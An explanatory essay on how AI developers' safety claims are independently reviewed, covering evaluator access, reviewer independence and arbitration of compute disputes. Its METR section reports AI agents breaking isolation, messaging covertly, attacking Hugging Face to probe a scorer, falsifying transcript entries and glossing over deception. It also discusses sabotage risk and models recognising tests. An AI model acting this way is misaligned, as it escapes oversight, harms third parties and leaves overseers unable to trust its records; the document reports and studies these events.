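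OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that a monitoring system was switched off for a week in August. Apollo could look for the gap in the logs, but if August fell outside the agreed period, it would need OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, but it could not repeat what the engineer said.

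OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its findings. As in METR's arrangement with Anthropic, no outsider decides whether a redaction was justified.

Critics compared these terms with a promise that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made in September to give evaluators "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. She argues that employees help reviewers find what they have overlooked. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and the choice of reviewers, but concludes that they do not meet Altman's promise.

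OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. The critics are right about the promise, since employees normally have Slack accounts and can talk to colleagues without an approved list. Apollo calls the pilot a first step towards broader access. Its reports could still be good evidence on the four claims, but Apollo is less likely to discover a problem that nobody thought to include in the agreement.

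METR had proposed its own conditions on 14 October, the day before Anthropic announced its tiers. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Timely publication matters because a developer that cannot block a report might still delay it until a newer model has replaced the one it describes. Apollo's terms meet much of the condition on openness, since Apollo can list the questions it could not assess, but they fall short on private interviews. METR's arrangement at Anthropic seems closer to what it asked for. METR says in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* that its report will describe the scope of its work, its access and other limitations.

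More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter from evaluators that sets out similar minimum conditions. The letter also asks for protection from retaliation, which became an issue at OpenAI soon afterwards.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of a July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

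In a statement on 9 October, OpenAI accused all three researchers of violating clear policies on sensitive information (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*). It said its investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described, and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. It did not give details. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes an earlier Wall Street Journal report that the alleged offence was sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

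Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni said he was told that he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and denied leaking intellectual property. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) cites the researchers' open letter, which says he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang said the remaining staff would conclude that they could lose their jobs for working closely with outside groups.

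An outsider would need to see the messages to know which account is right. Both could be partly true, because an employee whose job is to talk to a reviewer could still share something that company policy forbids. A contract could make such disputes less likely by stating what employees may tell the reviewer and requiring the developer to give specific reasons before punishing anyone for what they shared.

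OpenAI's list of approved employees may partly serve this purpose, since the employees on it have permission to talk. But it discourages everyone else from talking, including people who know about a problem the approved employees have missed. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk freely, which is better for the reviewer, although employees might want to know what happens if they say too much.

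Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but six weeks later OpenAI included METR among the four assessors. He still saw the November terms as a quiet retreat from Altman's promise, and argued that embedded auditing would achieve its aims only if auditors had the same access as employees.

### Four levels of assurance

A report can be called an "independent review" whether the reviewer saw a few documents or spent months inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence an audit justifies.

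| Level | Access and reliance on the company | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, which focuses mainly on particular systems and relies heavily on information from the company | A baseline for all developers of advanced models |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a wider view of its risks | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
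| AAL-3 | Access to the full range of relevant systems and processes, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough access to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Access grows with the level and can include the model's internals, its training process, the company's compute allocation, records of management decisions and interviews with staff. To protect secrets, the company could show some documents to only a few auditors, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise material too sensitive for auditors to read, but the auditors would then have to trust the summary.

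For a compute claim, an AAL-1 audit might recalculate the total from the developer's figures. An AAL-2 audit could probably compare those figures with scheduler logs and cloud bills. At AAL-4, the auditors would have to rule out unlisted chips, like the 5,000 in the compute accounting example, which they could not do from the developer's documents alone.

METR's access at Anthropic looks closest to AAL-2. Apollo will see a lot of detail about training at OpenAI, but the narrow scope of its work is more typical of AAL-1. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has agreed to anything like AAL-4. The proposal's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, which could expect more work if companies adopted it.

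### Who chooses the reviewer and who pays

Anthropic says that its evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes the best-known warning, Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and overlooked signs of fraud. Koivula and Tlaie also cite research on financial auditing which found that such incentives bias results in favour of management, even without outright fraud.

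The choice of reviewer can distort the result even if every reviewer is honest. Suppose there are five reviewers who use different methods, and each has a 60 per cent chance of finding a particular claim unsupported. If the developer must accept one at random, it has a 40 per cent chance of a favourable report. If it can work out their likely views in advance and choose among them, the chance that at least one would favour the claim is

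1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92 per cent.

This assumes that the five reach their views independently. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Standard terms would prevent a developer from rewarding the reviewer that asks for the least access, but the developer could still choose the reviewer whose opinions suit it best.

People also move between AI companies and the organizations that review them. Former employees of AI companies make good reviewers, but they may still hold shares that they cannot sell for years. Reviewers may hope for a job at the company they are examining. Brundage and colleagues call for disclosure of financial relationships and a waiting period before moves in either direction. A long waiting period would probably lead some of the best candidates to stay at the AI companies, and the field has few other experts.

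Goodfire is an example of a reviewer with several ties to the developer it reviews. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The arrangement may make OpenAI's models safer, but it is weak evidence for anyone who doubts what OpenAI says about them.

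Reviewers with small budgets depend more on each client. Koivula and Tlaie describe many reviewers as small organisations that depend on AI companies or on unpredictable donations. METR is now an exception. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It had also received support in 2024 from the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme, and AI companies have given it compute credits in the past. With that much money, METR can probably afford to lose a client, but its independence also depends on who gave the money.

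Reviewers need access as well as money. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, stood by the findings of their Hugging Face report, but acknowledged that how they drafted, edited and redacted it was influenced by the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

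There is also evidence that a reviewer can criticise a developer without losing access. In May 2026, METR published a review of the section on automated research in one of Anthropic's risk reports, and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). One problem was a staff survey that METR considered too small, coarse and badly framed to provide much evidence about risk. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR its highest level of access. This is better evidence of independence than a contract clause, but it is only one case, and Anthropic was by then under public pressure to admit evaluators.

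### Pooled funding and assigned reviewers

To break the financial link, Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that would choose and pay the reviewers. Each leading company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For companies spending $19 billion to $100 billion, that is roughly $10 million to $50 million each, similar to what large American companies pay for a financial audit. A single contribution at the top of that range would be about 70 per cent of what METR raised in six months, so the fund could support several reviewers.

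The money would still come from the companies under review. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, start the fund and that an independent non-profit run it, with advice from industry and civil society. A separate administrator would also help the companies comply with competition law, which can restrict cooperation between rivals. But the largest contributors could threaten to leave if they disliked a report, so the fund would need long commitments or a large reserve to resist that pressure.

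Having a third party assign the reviewer would solve the problem of the five honest reviewers, but the developer would lose some control over security. Reviewers are attractive targets for hackers because they hold secrets from several companies. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models in March and had tried in May to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. The May attempt failed, and METR believes that the attackers did not obtain sensitive information. A developer could reasonably refuse to give its unreleased models to a reviewer with worse defences.

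As a compromise, the fund could keep a list of reviewers who have passed a security check and randomly assign one with the right expertise. The developer could object on specific grounds, such as a reviewer's work for a competitor, but could not keep objecting until it got the reviewer it wanted. For some subjects, the list might contain only two or three names, which would make random assignment less useful.

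Koivula and Tlaie would also rotate reviewers after a set period, as British rules require for auditors of listed companies. A new reviewer has less reason to protect old conclusions but must spend time learning how the company works, and that knowledge is much of the benefit of an embedded team like METR's. Brundage and colleagues would instead add a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees auditors of listed companies in the United States, with the power to withdraw their accreditation. This body could punish a reviewer for careless or biased work without replacing the good ones every few years, but somebody would have to pay for it and staff it from the same small group of experts.

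## Review bodies that report but do not rule

A reviewer with good access still cannot make a developer act on its findings. If METR reports that a safeguard failed, Anthropic can fix it, dispute the finding or do nothing. Many older oversight bodies have the same limitation, yet some have changed the behaviour of governments and large companies.

### From complaint to follow-up

Suppose a reviewer without power to rule takes up the dispute over the model declared at 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The review would have six stages:

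1. Something triggers it, such as a customer's complaint, an incident or a date set in a contract.
2. The reviewer and the developer agree on a mandate, meaning the questions the review will answer. Here the question might be how much compute the model took from the start of pre-training until release.
3. The reviewer gathers facts from logs, interviews and re-runs.
4. The developer reads a draft and responds. It might object that the reviewer counted recomputation, which the European Commission excludes.
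5. The reviewer publishes a report.
6. Somebody else decides what to do about it, such as the developer's board, a customer or a regulator.

The fourth stage is the easiest to abuse. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured way to correct factual errors without unduly influencing the conclusions, but the two can be hard to tell apart. A developer that argues for a lower utilisation figure, for example, could be correcting an error or trying to change the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues would also send the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version.

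Review bodies also differ in how much they conclude in their reports. A body that publishes data might state only that 12,000 chips ran for 28 days at 40 per cent utilisation. A body that publishes findings would add that the run took about 1.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP and that the developer's records do not account for the gap. A body that makes recommendations might advise the developer to notify the European Commission. Recommendations are the most useful to readers who can't interpret the figures, but they also give the developer the most to dispute. The developer could accept the chip count and still argue that the body misread the guidelines.

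### METR and the attack on Hugging Face

The attack of July 2026 began during ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can exploit weaknesses in software. An agent passes a task by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data that proves it broke in. OpenAI (2026) says the models were running with reduced safeguards when they escaped their isolation and gained access to Hugging Face's systems.

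On 28 July, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents and submit the most serious to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers, as The Decoder reported. The next day it reached an agreement with OpenAI, which had asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, list the seven questions in their mandate:

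- Which models took part?
- What instructions did they have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason?
- Did they conceal their actions?
- Did they collaborate?
- Did the benchmark contribute to their behaviour? (OpenAI asked for this one.)

The mandate left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies. It also limited the period covered, which Fortune (2026) gives as 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues explain that the official window opened on 26 June, but almost all the records they read date from 7 July or later. According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure continued after 13 July. The report could therefore explain what the agents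 did to Hugging Face that week, but it could not assess whether OpenAI should have stopped them.

The three investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They began with about 285 transcripts, each a record of one agent's reasoning and actions, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they noted in their second draft that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. A reviewer without legal powers can evidently get more evidence by noting in writing what is missing, at least from a developer that cares how the published report will look.

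They also spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth.

Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had left messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. This changed the public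 account, because The Decoder had summarised OpenAI's July statement as saying that the agents broke in to steal solutions.

To check for missing transcripts, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their data covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. But more than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsified entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The falsifications they found were all small, obvious experiments, though they could not rule out that an agent had altered other records without being detected.

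The three investigators could not read over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. Greenblatt attributes roughly 5 per cent of the activity to Sol. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but say they might not have noticed if Sol had lied.

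OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the engagement. The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed the public version to quote 30, so the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted in the report.

OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day as the investigators' 91-page report. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the outside assessment informed its analysis and that advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated key findings. METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their mandate did not include checking its claims. The published terms did not require OpenAI or anyone else to respond to the investigators' findings.

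### What changed after METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's influence is easier to trace in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, because it has published several and recorded how the drafts changed. The series began with a pilot, for which METR received an unredacted risk report and a draft of Anthropic's internal review (METR, 2025).

According to the timeline in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared its draft report on 11 February and answered questions on more than two dozen points. METR sent back a draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic supplied a revised report on 3 March. METR then withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. In one of these, it had asked Anthropic to state more clearly what a model would have to be able to do to commit sabotage, preferably in terms that a test could refute.

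METR's main objections remained. It thought Claude Opus 4.6 might recognise artificial tests, which would make good behaviour in them less reassuring. It also recommended that Anthropic monitor close to 100 per cent of its internal use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, instead of 10 per cent. Still, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from sabotage by the model was "very low but not negligible".

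The next review found an error in the staff survey, which METR had already examined. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. At first, three said this was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with all five, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. In March, METR accepted that all five had changed their answers. By May, it had learned from Anthropic that one had never directly answered the question. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives a more accurate summary, in which 15 employees put the chance below 50 per cent after the follow-up and one gave no direct answer.

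One answer makes little difference to an estimate of risk. The coarse options mattered more, since the lowest, "<50% chance", did not distinguish a 1 per cent chance from a 49 per cent one. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but relied on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research.

METR published two versions of this review and advises readers to use the original. The updated version leaves out the objection about the missing answer because METR expected Anthropic to correct its report. If METR had published only that version, Anthropic could have fixed the mistake without the public learning that a reviewer had found it.

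Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has new sections on its threshold for automated AI research, on redactions, and on the governance and review of its risk reports. METR had raised these subjects, but the timing doesn't prove that METR caused the changes.

METR also gained more control over its own reports. In the spring, Anthropic could veto publication, and METR said it wanted to remove that power. Anthropic still had the veto over the next review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it made no redactions and the conclusions did not change. By November, the terms METR disclosed mentioned only a right to redact.

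That month METR disagreed with Anthropic on a more important point, whether Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the models of 15 July had, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. In a companion report, based on about 11 weeks of access to internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models around twice as fast as a year earlier. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, redactions limited how precisely METR could report this acceleration.

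Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied the same day in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised the company's own analysis within weeks. He also wrote "We redacted a lot", and accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that the redacted details could help competitors go faster and so increase the risks that worried METR. That may be right, but a dispute over a compute claim can depend on a difference of 20 per cent, and a report that gave only "around twice" would not settle it.

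### Three older models

| | World Bank Inspection Panel | Nuclear test-ban organisation | National Advertising Division |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the process | A complaint by two or more people who say a Bank project has harmed them or is likely to | Nothing, because its stations run all the time | A complaint, usually by a competitor, or NAD's own monitoring |
| What it produces | Findings on whether the Bank followed its own policies | Measurements and lists of detected events | Findings and recommendations on advertisements |
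| Who acts on the result | The Bank's board | Individual states | The advertiser, or a regulator if the advertiser refuses |

The World Bank's board created the Inspection Panel in 1993. The Bank's management responds to a complaint before the Panel recommends whether to investigate, and the board must approve any investigation. After the Panel reports, management has six weeks to propose remedies, and the board decides whether they are good enough. The Panel's three members can never work for the Bank again, so they are not tempted to favor it in the hope of a later job, as people who review AI developers still can be.

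The Panel can change what the Bank does, but not always what the borrower does. In 2000 it found serious breaches of Bank policy in a plan to resettle nearly 58,000 people in Qinghai, in western China. When the Bank's directors would not let the project go ahead without further review, China withdrew its funding request and said it would continue the project with its own money. An investor could commission a similar report on an AI developer and withhold funding if the findings were bad, but a developer with other investors might not need the money.

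The organisation set up to monitor the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty leaves governments to judge whether an event was a nuclear explosion. Its stations record tremors, sound waves and radioactive material, and its analysts in Vienna estimate where and when each event took place. The stations recorded all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. About two weeks after the first, in 2006, a station in northern Canada also detected traces of radioactive xenon.

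The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force, because several countries that must ratify it have not. States therefore can't yet use its on-site inspection procedure. They can also stop sending monitoring data. In August 2019, after a fatal explosion at a Russian missile test site, several monitoring stations in Russia stopped transmitting data, and a Russian official said that sharing it was voluntary.

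A similar body for AI could publish the number of chips in each large data centre and the electricity they use, without saying whether anybody had broken a rule. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists both measurements among the things a verification system could track, and suggests that verification could help to create "a common, trusted source of information" about AI. The AI body would have a harder job than the test-ban organisation, which can detect an explosion in North Korea from a station in Japan. Most good evidence about compute comes from inside the developer's own buildings, where the developer could switch off the sensors.

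The National Advertising Division, which handled the hearing-aid dispute between Starkey and Sonova, is the closest of the three to a court. Both sides submit evidence and arguments, and either can ask a review board to reconsider the decision. An advertiser can show NAD its trade secrets without giving them to the challenger, as long as it provides a summary. This confidentiality would suit AI developers, whose most likely challengers would be their competitors.

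NAD has reviewed claims about AI products. In 2025 it questioned Apple's use of "available now" to advertise Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features that Apple was releasing in stages, and recommended that Apple modify or drop the claim. Apple disagreed with part of the decision but agreed to follow the recommendations. The same year, NAD examined Microsoft's claims that up to 75 per cent of users said its Copilot assistant made them more productive. It found that the research measured people's impressions of their productivity and did not support a claim about actual productivity. Microsoft also agreed to comply. In both cases NAD could compare the wording with the evidence the company supplied, so it didn't have to test a model.

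BBB National Programs, the non-profit organisation that runs NAD, reports a compliance rate of more than 90 per cent. But changing an advertisement costs little, and a developer would probably be less cooperative if a reviewer recommended delaying a new model for three months. NAD also covers only advertising, so it couldn't review a compute figure that a developer had reported only to a regulator.

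### The case for reports without rulings

Developers have less to fear from a report than from a binding decision, so they are probably more willing to give the reviewer access. OpenAI agreed to METR's investigation 16 days after the period under investigation ended, while its staff were still working out what had happened. The investigators published their report four weeks after the agreement. If they could have imposed a fine, OpenAI's lawyers would presumably have wanted to settle the rules of evidence first, and the nine researchers might have spoken less freely.

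A reviewer can also publish a conclusion without being sure of it. METR could say it was "plausible" that Anthropic's models had crossed a threshold, and Wijk and colleagues could report what Sol had found and explain why they did not fully trust it. An adjudicator asked whether the models had crossed the threshold would have to decide that they had or had not, or rule against the side with the burden of proof.

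Preparing for a review can expose problems before the reviewer writes anything. Anthropic disclosed three security incidents in July 2026 after a scan of about 141,000 test transcripts. In August, while assembling material for METR, the company's staff noticed that the scan had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts, though METR had no power to order this, and found no other incidents as serious.

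### The case against

A developer can ignore a review body's findings. METR advised Anthropic to monitor nearly all internal use of Claude Code, but Anthropic had no obligation to follow the advice or explain a refusal. Publicity puts some pressure on developers, but this depends on whether journalists and customers understand the finding. For example, a story about 700 agents attacking a company spreads more easily than a criticism of the answer options in a staff survey.

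Developers can also refuse the next review, or agree to it on narrower terms. The developers most willing to accept scrutiny may be the ones that need it least. OpenAI and Anthropic have both accepted reviews by METR, but a company that had secretly trained a model above a legal threshold would have a strong reason to refuse.

Some companies have a person or body that could order a review without waiting for management. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body within the company's governance structure, can request an outside review of a risk report. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the Trust had not requested one for the August report, and he thinks it should at least request one next time.

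### What makes a report matter

The World Bank's procedure gives the report to people who can act on it and sets a deadline for management's reply. An AI company's contract with a reviewer could do the same. Within six weeks of receiving the report, the company would have to accept each finding, correct it with evidence, or give reasons for rejecting it, and the board would have to vote on any remedy. The company could still reject every finding, but it couldn't ignore the report. The reviewer should also return after, say, six months, because a company that promises to monitor more of its agents may not do it.

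The threat of referral makes cooperating with NAD the safer choice for most companies. An advertiser that takes part and follows the recommendations usually avoids a referral, while one that refuses can expect NAD to send the case to a regulator, often the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. If NAD instead referred every advertiser whose claims it found unsupported, companies would have much less reason to take part.

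A reviewer of compute claims could use the same rule. Suppose it finds that training the model declared at 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP took 1.1 × 10²⁵. If the developer corrects its figure and notifies the European Commission, the reviewer does nothing more. If the developer refuses or withholds the logs, the reviewer sends the unredacted report to the Commission. The contract would have to permit this referral, since the developer could otherwise block it as a breach of confidentiality. The EU's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can already alert the Commission to some risks, and state audit laws could create similar channels in the United States.

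A referral's usefulness depends on the body that receives it. The FTC doesn't have to act on NAD's referrals, and the European Commission could decide that a small excess over the threshold is not worth pursuing. If the disputed figure appears only in a private contract, regulators may have no interest in it, and a customer that wants its money back will need someone who can order the developer to pay.

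## Experts, arbitrators and authorities whose decisions bind

Suppose a customer paid a $20 million fee for the right to build on the model declared at 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In the contract, the developer promised that training had taken less than 10²⁵ FLOP, counted by the European Commission's rules, and agreed to refund the fee if it had taken more. A reviewer now puts the total at about 1.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer attributes the difference to recomputation and refuses to refund the fee.

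Depending on the contract, the customer could take the dispute to an expert, an arbitral tribunal or a court. A public authority such as the European Commission could also decide whether the model passed the threshold, but its decision would not get the customer a refund.

| | Expert determination | Arbitration | Public authority | Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the decision-maker | The parties, or a professional body they name | The parties, or an arbitral institution | A statute gives the authority its role | The state |
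| Who proves what | Often nobody, because the expert investigates | Each side proves the facts it relies on | Usually the authority proves a breach | Usually the claimant proves its case |
| Protection of secrets | The contract | Private hearings and the tribunal's orders | Legal duties of secrecy and limited access to the file | Special orders, since hearings are usually public |
| Grounds of challenge | Fraud, bias or answering the wrong question | Unfair procedure, lack of authority and a few others | Errors of law, fact or procedure | Appeal, mainly on points of law |
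| Legal force | Binds as a contract | An award that courts in most countries will enforce | Binds under the statute, often with fines | A judgment that the state enforces |

### Choosing between the four routes

Expert determination suits a dispute over a number. The parties might choose an engineer who has run large training clusters. The engineer reads the logs, questions both sides and issues a decision, perhaps within weeks and usually without a hearing. The contract should state what happens if records are missing, because otherwise the engineer may have to guess.

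English courts generally uphold an expert's decision even if it contains a mistake, as long as the expert answered the question in the contract. Suppose the contract asks an engineer to measure compute under the Commission's rules, which exclude recomputation. The decision stands if the engineer excludes recomputation but underestimates how much took place, but a court can set it aside if the engineer counts recomputation, because the engineer has then answered a different question. Some contracts also allow a challenge for an obvious error, such as a misplaced decimal point. The parties should ask for written reasons, since without them the loser may never find out what the engineer counted.

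Arbitration is closer to a trial, and it suits disputes that also involve the meaning of the contract or the honesty of a witness. Often each side picks one arbitrator, and those two or an institution pick the third. The parties exchange written arguments and documents and question each other's witnesses at a hearing, and the arbitrators then issue an award that explains their reasons. The arbitrators can order either side to produce its logs, but they may need a court's help to get records from a cloud provider that never agreed to the arbitration.

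Arbitration hearings are private, but many countries' laws do not clearly require the parties to keep what they learn secret, so the contract should require this. Many tribunals use the International Bar Association's rules on evidence as a guide. Under these rules, if a developer objects to producing a very sensitive document, the tribunal can in exceptional cases appoint an independent expert to read it and report on the objection, so that neither the arbitrators nor the customer see it. The losing party can rarely challenge an award on the grounds that the tribunal got the facts wrong. English law allows some appeals on points of law, but the parties can exclude them.

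A court has more power over outsiders than an arbitrator does, and can order a cloud provider to hand over its billing records. It also offers a fuller appeal. The drawback for a developer is publicity, although judges can limit it. In American software cases, for example, courts often let only the other side's outside lawyers and experts read the source code, on a computer with no internet connection. Publicity benefits everyone else, because if a court decided whether work lost in a crash counts towards a training total, other developers could read the judgment and follow it. An arbitral award on the same question might stay private.

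A public authority usually both investigates a case and decides it. It can act without a contract or a paying customer, but the developer may suspect that the officials who built the case will be reluctant to drop it. The right to court review therefore matters more here than in arbitration.

### How a judge learns what the logs mean

Most judges and arbitrators have never run a training cluster, so they depend on experts. Usually each side hires its own. English courts require these experts to put their duty to the court above their duty to the client, but a party can still consult several engineers and call the one whose opinion helps it most.

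A tribunal can instead appoint its own expert, who works for neither side. That can be cheaper, but if the arbitrators cannot tell when the expert is wrong, the expert in effect decides the case. Both sides therefore need to see the expert's report and data and be able to question the expert.

Judges and arbitrators can also tell the two sides' experts to meet without the lawyers and write a joint statement of what they agree on, what they dispute and why. In the refund dispute, it might look like this:

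| Point | Developer's expert | Customer's expert |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and running time | 12,000 for 28 days | Agreed |
| Utilisation, including recomputation | 40 per cent | Agreed |
| All operations performed | 1.15 × 10²⁵ | Agreed |
| Share of the forward pass that the chips repeated | 59 per cent | 25 per cent |
| Total without recomputation | 9.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.07 × 10²⁵ |

The arbitrators now only have to determine whether the chips repeated more than about 46 per cent of the forward pass, rather than understand the whole training run. Repeating the entire pass would take 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the total falls below 10²⁵ FLOP if the repeated share was above that threshold.

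A supervised test could probably settle that. The tribunal would approve a written plan, and both experts would watch an engineer re-run ten minutes of training with the original code and settings, and count the repeated operations. If the developer changed its settings during the original run, the experts would need to test segments from before and after the change. Similarly, in English patent courts, a party that wants to rely on an experiment has to describe it to the other side in advance, and the other side can ask to see it repeated.

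The same approach works for a capability claim if the tribunal controls which model the experts test and keeps the tasks secret until the test begins. If the experts still disagree, some tribunals question them together so each can respond immediately to the other's answers. This makes it harder for an expert to evade questions with jargon, although a confident speaker may still seem more convincing than a careful one.

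### When a party withholds evidence

If a developer refuses to produce its logs, the customer cannot prove what they contain. Judges and arbitrators can then draw an adverse inference, which means they assume the missing evidence would have hurt the party that withheld it.

The idea goes back at least to an English case of 1722, in which a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop. An apprentice removed the stones, and the shop would not return them. The judge told the jury to assume that the stones were the finest that would fit the setting, unless the goldsmith produced them.

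Before drawing an inference against a party that fails to produce evidence, a tribunal will usually check that the evidence probably exists, that the party controls it, that the other side asked for it, and that the party has no good explanation for not producing it. The inference must also fit the rest of the evidence. Suppose the developer's invoices list 13,000 chips at the site, but it produces logs for only 12,000. If the other 1,000 worked on the same run for the same 28 days, they would add a twelfth to the declared total and bring it to 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The tribunal could reasonably infer that they did, and order the refund. It could not infer that the run used 10²⁶ FLOP, because 1,000 extra chips could not have done nearly that much computation.

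Developers may have an innocent reason for missing records. A company that routinely deletes scheduler logs after 90 days may have deleted them before anyone complained. American federal courts allow this kind of inference from lost electronic records only if the party that lost them meant to deprive the other side of them. The contract could prevent this argument by listing which records the developer must keep and for how long.

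Trade secrets are a weaker excuse for withholding evidence, because the tribunal can limit who sees it. If the developer refuses to show the logs even to one independent expert at the developer's own premises, the tribunal has good reason to suspect that the developer has motives besides protecting its secrets.

### The Microsoft–OpenAI panel

A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft briefly relied on something like expert determination. In October 2025, the companies announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI) (OpenAI and Microsoft, 2025). AGI usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual work, but there is no agreed definition.

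A great deal of money depended on the panel's decision. OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep exclusive rights to offer OpenAI's models to other developers through its Azure cloud service until AGI. OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a reason to resist. Under the previous arrangement, OpenAI could declare AGI without a panel's approval.

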